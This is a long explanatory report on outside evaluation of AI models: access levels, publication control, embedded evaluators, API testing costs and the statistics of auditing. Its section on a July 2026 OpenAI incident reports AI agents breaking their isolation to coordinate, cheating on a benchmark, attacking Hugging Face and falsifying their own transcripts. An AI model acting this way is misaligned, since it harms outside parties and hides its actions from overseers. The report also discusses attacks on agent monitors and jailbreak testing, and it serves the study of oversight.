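| AL1 | Prompts and answers before release, chains of thought, and versions without training to refuse | System prompt (the company's standing instructions), topics in the training data, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
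| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds the company's test methods and more of the product's settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations and safety filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Some evaluators get less than even the lowest level provides. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Two of them, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. A week is five business days, a quarter of the time the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

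A week is long enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to fix mistakes. If evaluators discover on Wednesday that their software has been cutting off the model's answers, they have two days to fix it and rerun everything. A model can also fail a test because the evaluators didn't give it suitable tools, and finding that out takes time. Rushed testing therefore tends to miss dangerous abilities, but it can also exaggerate them if nobody has time to check a surprising result.

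Better access of one kind can sometimes compensate for a shortage of another. Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question. With black-box access they have to ask it hundreds of times and count, but if they can see word probabilities, they can get a good estimate from one query. Documentation, however, can't replace white-box access for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. More documentation also doesn't make up for a lack of time, since an evaluator with three days left won't get much from another thousand pages of test reports.

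The levels are less distinct than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but they give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2, which they say allows time for both. They relied on public information, so they may have missed more generous private arrangements. They knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed commercial model, but thought the companies were clearly able to provide AL2.

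Some evaluators have had more time since then. METR, a California non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also lists two projects in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

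### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an outside investigation concerns a hack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit known flaws in programs. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the benchmark would score them.

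OpenAI brought in three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They set out their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, equal in value to 400 of OpenAI's largest ordinary research grants.

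The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI added the seventh, which was reasonable because the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, though a company also has an interest in a finding that a benchmark was partly to blame.

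The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intruders got, how well OpenAI investigated, whether its planned fixes would help and how training had produced the behaviour. The period under investigation ran from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards, which is probably why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the starting date. The investigators couldn't pursue OpenAI's statements that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May and that they went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July.

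OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had done and thought, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied another 200 or so, but the full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited METR's researchers back on 5 and 6 August. They had asked for a broader set of data, but OpenAI had decided to proceed without it because collecting it would take too long. During the visit, the researchers tested how complete the existing data was. They took a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts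 covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then collected a far more complete set and invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August. This time, they could trace nearly all of a sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. They also discovered that some agents had learned to falsify their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes they found were all small tests, but a report written after the first or second visit would have missed them.

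OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, which it had no obligation to offer. But how much the report could cover depended on its willingness to extend access. If OpenAI had stopped at the two days it first offered, the public report would have contained little about the central questions, and OpenAI could still have said that independent experts had investigated.

### What six days couldn't settle

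The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but transcripts record only what the agents did in July. With the model running, the investigators could have changed one condition at a time, for example by telling an agent that a person was watching, to see whether it still joined the attack.

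They also relied on OpenAI's tools to read the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), far too much for three people to read in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Sol made mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data for one chart. It was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

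The researchers spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI staff, whom they described as forthcoming. But the researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset, which is hard without knowing what exists. In the terms of Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, they had very detailed information on the agents' behaviour, little time and no access to the main model. None of the taxonomy's three access levels describes that combination well, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for testing a model before release.

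OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts. OpenAI also removed some figures, parts of the methods and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR's main protection was a statement at the front of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

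METR's statement is useful because OpenAI could not have suppressed an important finding without readers knowing unless METR signed something false. But the statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, and those conclusions answered only the seven questions. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's orders. The agreement had already ruled out analyzing that training, so there was no analysis to redact.

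OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, and says in it that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR did not vouch for OpenAI's report. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

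One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the "extremely restrictive terms for access". The commenter wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That is a demanding standard, since the board has legal powers and doesn't need an airline's invitation. METR was much more positive and called the exercise an excellent precedent, which is fair compared with the usual alternative, in which a company investigates itself and publishes what it likes.

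### Who decides what evaluators can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that publication would expose trade secrets.

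The companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, those people said. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of them. These were bargaining positions in unfinished negotiations, and both companies disputed parts of the account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

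Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently has some merit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many early evaluations treated models as chatbots and simply asked them questions. Someone who tests a modern agent that way may badly underestimate it, and it helps everyone if the company spots the error before publication. But a right to comment would be enough for that, whereas a right of approval also lets the company stop a correct report. The approval requirement also applies to the evaluators least able to resist it, since a new firm has no reputation that would make a public quarrel embarrassing for Anthropic.

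The public promises and the private demands may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still remove the facts that support them. The four companies in METR's joint exercise could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but "had no editorial control", in METR's words as reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This arrangement works well only when the conclusions don't depend on the secrets. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The way OpenAI trained the Hugging Face agents is an example, because rivals could copy it and it may also explain the attack.

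In September, OpenAI set out what it wants from safety assessors in a document with four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). It wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and to check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in practice. It also wants them to test its safeguards with grey-box access. This scope is much broader than that of the Hugging Face investigation, which covered seven questions and excluded safeguards entirely.

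Under the principles, companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Security researchers routinely give companies such time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. There needs to be a deadline, though, or a company could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely by making the repair slowly. Being able to request redactions gives a company less control than a right to redact, but only if the evaluator can refuse without losing access.

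### Evaluators who work inside the company

The Hugging Face investigators kept finding that their data was incomplete. Embedded evaluation is meant to avoid that by placing outsiders inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a report that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the same announcement that this isn't how it should work.

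The following month, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). An evaluator who can search those systems doesn't have to guess which dataset to request, and may find a problem that nobody thought to include in a list of agreed questions.

Deeper access gives companies more to worry about. Reuters reported fears that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. This could happen without anyone stealing a file, because someone who has learned at one company why a training method failed can't easily forget it at the next. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which only gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed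 that they hadn't reached any sensitive information.

One measure under discussion would have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. This resembles the inspection offered in Pickett, where a company representative would have watched the defence's expert read the code. An observer can stop evaluators from copying files, but also learns which suspicions they are pursuing. Employees may also be less candid with evaluators when a colleague is in the room.

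The companies are also discussing a rule that would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An organisation would lose little if the rule applied only to individuals, because it could assign different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't embed staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few organisations can do this work, and each company would then have even fewer to choose from. Each evaluator would also depend more on a single company.

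Charnock and colleagues suggest less drastic precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and logs of who opened which file. These would protect most secrets without telling the company in advance what the evaluator will conclude. They still take staff time to run, which is a burden for a company that isn't legally obliged to invite anyone.

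Outside commentators doubt that access alone is enough. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access yields useful results. The Hugging Face investigation supports that concern, because for two of the three visits the researchers had hundreds of genuine, unredacted transcripts and still couldn't see most of the attack.

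The companies can fairly argue that imperfect outside testing is better than none. OpenAI argues that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency to approve its own work. The companies have also let outsiders see things that no paying API customer can. It is less clear whether evaluators given this access will say everything they think.

### Needing the next invitation

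METR has been unusually open about this pressure. It says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Those considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

Even a small risk of losing access can put pressure on an evaluator to leave out a damaging finding. Suppose the evaluator values including the finding at D and its future access to the company at A, and including the finding raises the chance of losing that access by r. The evaluator gains by including it only if D > r × A. If it values access 20 times as much as including the finding, a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing access is enough to cancel the benefit.

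This can happen even if the evaluator isn't greedy. METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money. But it does need access to models and records that only OpenAI can supply. An evaluator that sincerely wants to prevent disasters may decide that one blunt paragraph isn't worth losing the chance to catch something worse next year. If the company is also paying the evaluator, as Anthropic is paying Faculty, it has even more to lose.

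The same reasoning suggests that pressure would affect tone before it affected findings. Evaluators lose little by softening their wording and may greatly reduce the risk of offence, whereas leaving out a major result would defeat the purpose of the work. METR's footnote fits this pattern, since METR also says there that it edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those edits probably improved the report, but readers cannot tell them from any that only made it more comfortable for OpenAI.

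There is good evidence that invited evaluators can criticise a company and keep their access. Anthropic asked METR to review a section of its February 2026 risk report on the dangers of AI that automates research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and gave little information about the overall risk. METR still went on to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, received employee-level access in October and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

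Dropping METR after a bad review would have been conspicuous, and much of the value of inviting it comes from its reputation for independence. A little-known firm has less protection. A company could decline to renew that firm's contract after a critical report, and outsiders would have little to notice. The public also wouldn't see a finding that an evaluator had decided to leave out. METR's published criticisms show that a well-funded organisation with a strong reputation can be candid, but they don't show how often less secure evaluators hold back.

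## What does it cost to test a model through its API?

Researchers without an invitation, or who don't want to depend on one, can pay for the API like any other customer. A test made of short questions might cost $1 on a small model and $100 on a leading one. Testing an agent on long tasks can cost thousands of dollars, and limits on new accounts can stretch the work over weeks. Researchers also lose time and results, especially when a company changes or retires the model they are studying.

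### How the bill adds up

Companies charge one price for the tokens a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the tokens the model writes (output). The bill for a test is roughly

tasks × runs per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading

Researchers run each task several times because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same input. Many teams also pay to have a second model grade the answers.

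Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 short questions five times each, with 300 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the test would cost $112, with $12 for the questions and $100 for the answers. The same test would cost $1.40 with GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI listed at $0.10 and $0.50 in September. If the researcher used a model to grade the answers, and it read 1,000 tokens and wrote 50 for each one, grading would add about 63 cents with Luna or $50 with Astra.

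Reasoning can make a test cost far more than these figures, because companies bill it as output. If Astra wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the $112 test would cost $1,112.

Agents cost more because they typically send their whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each step, of which the model writes 500. It sends 108,000 tokens at the last step and 2.95 million over the whole run. One run on Astra costs $24.60, nearly all of it for text the model has already processed. Running 100 such tasks three times each costs $7,380.

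Caching can remove most of that cost. The company stores text it has already processed and charges much less to reuse it, $0.40 per million tokens for Astra. If caching worked perfectly, each run would cost about $3.22 and the whole test about $965, but it often works less well. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) repeatedly sent the same long documents to several companies' models. In the largest games, about 2 million tokens per game came from Anthropic's cache, but only 127,000 from OpenAI's.

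### How limits turn hours into weeks

The short test involves 4 million tokens. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 1 million tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier, so the test could finish in four minutes. The agent test involves about 890 million tokens and would take 15 hours at that rate, if cached text counts toward the limit. In 2025, the lowest paid tier at first allowed only 30,000 tokens a minute for GPT-5, so the agent test would have taken almost three weeks.

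At OpenAI, anyone who can afford the agent test can now run it quickly. Once a customer has bought $500 of credit in total, their limit rises to 40 million tokens a minute, enough in theory to finish the test in 22 minutes. But OpenAI asks customers using more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so about two hours is more realistic.

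Anthropic's spending caps can cause a much longer delay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same basic prices as OpenAI's for Astra, with cheaper reuse of cached text, so the agent test would cost about $795. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a spending cap of $500 a month for the first standard tier, and new customers may start with lower limits. At that tier's maximum speed, the account would reach the cap after about 47 minutes. Unless Anthropic agreed to raise the limit, the researcher would then have to wait until the first of the next month to run the remaining half hour of work. Without caching, the test would cost $7,380 and take 15 calendar months under the same cap.

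OpenAI also takes 40% off eligible Astra requests if the customer agrees to wait up to eight hours for an answer, which would cut the cost of the short test to about $67. This works for independent questions, but an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step, so 50 steps at eight hours each could take more than two weeks.

### What researchers have spent

Researchers can test a model with last year's level of ability for much less than before, but they may pay more to test the newest model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined historical token prices with records of how many tokens models used on benchmarks. It found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the newest leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year,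 because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

Agent benchmarks cost the most to run. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected these costs from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, in June 2026. Each figure covers one pass through the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
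| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairing software, with images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

Three passes of the last benchmark with Claude 5 would cost $6,810. It is hard to budget for a test from a price list, so a researcher needs a pilot run to find out what it will cost. In the table, Gemini is the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified but the cheapest on SWE-bench Multimodal.

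Such costs have limited some studies. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI research agents find the answers to test questions online. They ran an open agent on thousands of medical questions but gave three commercial agents only 100 each, because testing those was "costly and time-consuming". Even in this small test, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of its 100 questions.

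*Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), a study of AI agents that hunt for software bugs, capped most experiments at $1,000 or 100 starting cases. It used only Claude Opus 4.6, and the budget didn't allow enough repeats for statistical confidence. Much smaller sums can also change a study. *AgentAudit* (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash because the team's account had no free quota for Pro. Flash often failed to use its tools correctly, which made its safety score hard to compare with those of the other four models.

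Other useful research costs very little. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that apply fixed rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672, below the required 680, describes the danger of losing their home. Such stories had almost no effect across eight models, far less than researchers have typically found in people. The benchmark has only 162 short prompts, so sending each one ten times to eight models would take 12,960 queries. At 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens per query, that would cost about $2 at Luna's prices or $156 at Astra's.

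Potash's study was also cheap for its size. Six models played 408 games in which one copy of a model had to identify a Wikipedia paragraph by asking another copy yes-or-no questions. The study cost $363, with each model costing between $16 and $121. Running time was probably the tighter limit. Each model took between 3.6 and 25.3 hours, and the total was about 73 hours, partly because of an outage at one company.

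The main difference between the cheap and expensive studies is how much text each run involves. Astra's tokens cost 80 times as much as Luna's, but the agent run described above uses about 3,700 times as many tokens as one short question. Outsiders can therefore check cheaply whether a chatbot treats loan applicants differently or gives bad medical advice, but finding out what an agent does after several hours of work costs much more. A $100 set of short questions would probably not have revealed anything like the Hugging Face attack.

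### Paying for the same test twice

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors permissive rate limits and enough computing power to verify and repeat their tests. Without that extra capacity, an ordinary software bug can use up the budget or affect the published results.

A software mistake nearly ruined Potash's results for Gemini. His software recognised Anthropic's label for an unfinished answer but not Google's, so it treated fragments of Gemini's abandoned reasoning as moves. This corrupted 33 of Gemini's 68 games, and Gemini appeared to have lost all eight of the largest ones. After Potash fixed the problem and lowered the reasoning setting, Gemini won six of those eight. His final set of Gemini games cost only $21, but the same mistake on a $2,270 benchmark could double a team's bill.

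Bugs can also make a model look better than it is. *Position* (2026) reports that its evaluation software had recorded every script failure as a success. Routine checks missed the error, and only a close search of the database revealed it.

Testing each additional company's models adds work. Two companies changed their API rules while Potash was running his study. When a request used only the old reasoning setting, Google's API applied the model's default without returning an error. xAI reported reasoning tokens separately from other output, so anyone who left them out would have underestimated the cost by about 90%.

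Two Chinese providers, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected some prompts without identifying the offending text. Potash needed 105 queries to isolate the three paragraphs that Moonshot was rejecting, which were about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. The companies didn't charge for rejected queries, but one paragraph could block a prompt of 126,000 tokens.

Safety filters can also cause a different model to answer a test question. In most Claude applications, when Fable 5.2's filters flag a biology question, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5 instead. API customers have to set up such a fallback themselves. Testing with the filters on suits a researcher who wants to know what the public can obtain. A researcher who wants to know what Fable itself can do would be misled unless they noticed the switch or obtained an exemption through Anthropic's verification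 programme.

### When the model changes or disappears

A customer requests a model by name, and the company decides which model answers. *Silent Updates* (2026), which sets out criteria for scoring companies' disclosure of changes, doesn't count a name as a version label if the company can redirect it to another model. Some names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, include a date to fix the version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no dated version of the model it describes. A researcher therefore can't use the name to prove that two tests reached the same model, though OpenAI may not have changed it.

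*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found a change of this kind in a fairness audit that used 36 names to vary a person's gender and origin. The model behind the name gpt-4.1 had changed since the first round in 2025. The saved answers from that round don't record which model produced them, so the team couldn't determine why. Claude's results also shifted within five weeks. The team had repeated each test only once, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or the difference was due to chance. More repeats would have helped, but they would have cost more.

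A change in the grader can cause the same trouble. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that judge other agents' work, an unannounced update to GPT-4o reversed the result of a replication. The replication had a sample of only eight, so chance may have contributed.

Test results are harder to reproduce on chatbots than on API models because the company can also change a chatbot's instructions, filters, memory features and choice of model. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) warns that a harmful answer from a health chatbot may disappear after an unannounced update. Patients benefit if the company has fixed the problem, but another researcher who then fails to reproduce the answer can't tell whether the company fixed it or the original finding was wrong.

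Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to name the version and settings an audit covers, and want the audit to expire when those change. They think some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Running the short test weekly for a year would cost $5,824, and running the agent test that often would cost about $50,000.

Once a company has withdrawn a model, nobody can rerun a study of it at any price. OpenAI now marks GPT-4.1 as deprecated, meaning it plans to withdraw the model, and Anthropic has done the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After that, a critic who suspects a bug like Potash's in a study of either model will have only the answers that the original team saved. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning to new users, so they can't repeat a study that trained GPT-4.1 on new examples, even while the original model is still on sale.

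### Ways to cut the cost

Batch discounts and caching save money without changing the test. Anthropic lets customers combine the two. Beyond that, most savings give up some information.

Shi and colleagues tried stopping agents early. They trained two small programs on records of earlier runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either program's confidence was high enough, it ended the run and recorded its prediction as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%, which would take roughly $230 off the $760 bill for GPT-5.5. Agents' measured success rates shifted by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and their ranking barely changed.

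That trade works well for a developer comparing coding agents but poorly for many safety tests. The method needs many earlier runs on the same benchmark, which a new safety test doesn't have. Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000 across three benchmarks. Early stopping also assumes that the researcher cares only about whether the agent completes the task. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the agent made its only repair at step 23 of 45, so stopping there would have saved about half the cost. But a safety researcher might want to watch the other 22 steps in case the agent deleted a log or contacted an outside server.

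Using fewer tasks is simpler. Running 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks with GPT-5.5 would cost about $152 instead of $760, though a smaller sample is more likely to miss rare failures. Researchers can also ask the model to reason less. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, a lower effort setting reduced the cost of one method from $16 to about $4 per case. With about $1,000 at either setting, the method found three real bugs. But a model may behave differently when it reasons less, so a safety test at low effort is weak evidence of how the model behaves for customers who use the highest setting.

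One team can pay for a set of runs and share the results for hundreds of others to analyse. Shi and colleagues could train their programs only because other teams had published their records. But shared records also contain the original team's bugs, and researchers can't use them to answer a question that requires a new prompt. If a team publishes its test questions, a model may also find the answers online, as Wang and colleagues found with Gemini. Teams can reduce that risk by sharing transcripts only with registered researchers, but this adds another application process.

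Company credits help with small projects. If caching worked perfectly and nothing went wrong, a $1,000 grant from OpenAI would cover the $965 agent test once, but not a second attempt.

Public computing programmes reduce researchers' dependence on the companies. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. With publicly funded chips, researchers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can keep the same version for as long as they like, which solves the problem of silent changes and retirement. They can't run Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra on these chips, because the companies don't let people download those models. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, but closed models mostly achieved the highest scores. Public chips are therefore most useful for studying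 how language models behave in general, and researchers who want to test the latest commercial product still have to pay the company that makes it.

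## How much weaker is an audit with fewer queries or less access?

In the earlier example, a short question to GPT-6.2 Astra cost a little over two cents, so $100 would buy about 4,500 questions. That is plenty to find a fault that appears in one answer in 100, but almost certainly too few to find one that appears in one in a million. Deeper access can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, and some audits hardly work without it.

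### What a small sample misses

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every N questions of some kind. The chance that n separate questions all get safe answers is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, a tester has to ask about 3N questions, which brings the chance of getting only safe answers below 5%. This report earlier used the same rule in reverse to put an upper limit on the chance of a lawsuit.

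Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the exact numbers and applied them to published safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 harmful requests.

| How often the model fails | Queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of seeing a failure in 520 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 41% |
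| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 0.5% |

A tester who sees no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 requests can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about one in 174 such requests. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur argues that for the rarest and most catastrophic failures, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

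When an audit estimates how often a model does something, halving the error takes four times as many queries, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If a model wrongly refuses 10% of harmless medical questions, a test with 100 questions will estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points 19 times in 20. Getting within 3 points takes 400 questions, and getting within 1.5 takes 1,600.

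Comparisons need even more queries, since both estimates are uncertain. If a tester asks 400 of those questions as a man and 400 as a woman, the measured gap in refusal rates could be off by about 4 points, so the tester could easily miss a real 3-point gap. Measuring the gap to within 1 point would take about 6,900 questions per group. Kaur calculated that a tester comparing an old model with a new one needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

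All these figures assume that the test questions are independent, but they seldom are. Benchmark writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts.

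Repeated runs have the same weakness. The short test priced earlier used 1,000 questions, each asked five times. If ρ were 0.5, its 5,000 answers would give about as much information about the overall failure rate as 1,700 independent answers. Repeats still show how consistent a model is, but a researcher looking for rare failures on a fixed budget should usually ask more questions, once each.

### Getting more from each query

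A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can learn far more than someone working through a fixed list. In Kaur's example, which uses invented rates, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to shift the odds that far.

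But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds of an unsafe model by only a third. A tester therefore has to know how often the attack works on both kinds of model, which means practising on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that AI labs routinely build such models for reference, but an outsider may not have one. The companies' terms also forbid adaptive attacks more clearly than any other kind of testing.

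Even a well-designed test covers far fewer queries than a popular model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times daily, but a tester with 3,000 queries would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing it at least once.

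Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures from small samples. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still have a small probability of complying, and that probability varies with the wording. They found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of wordings grows, so they could extend the trend beyond their sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

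A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but it is much better than a clean result that suggests no risk. Most of these experiments relied on word probabilities, so an outside researcher whose API returns only text would lose much of the saving in queries.

### Trading access for queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far access, data and computing power can replace one another in an audit. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers and then judges new cases. They varied the probe's access to the target model, its number of queries and its size, which stood in for computing power.

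At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the score or word probabilities behind that output. Higher levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained probes at every combination of the three resources and drew lines joining the combinations that gave equally good audits.

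If 1,000 queries with little access give as good an audit as 100 queries with more access, an auditor can make up for the limited access by running ten times as many queries. If no number of queries can make up for it, offering the auditor free query credits instead of access doesn't help.

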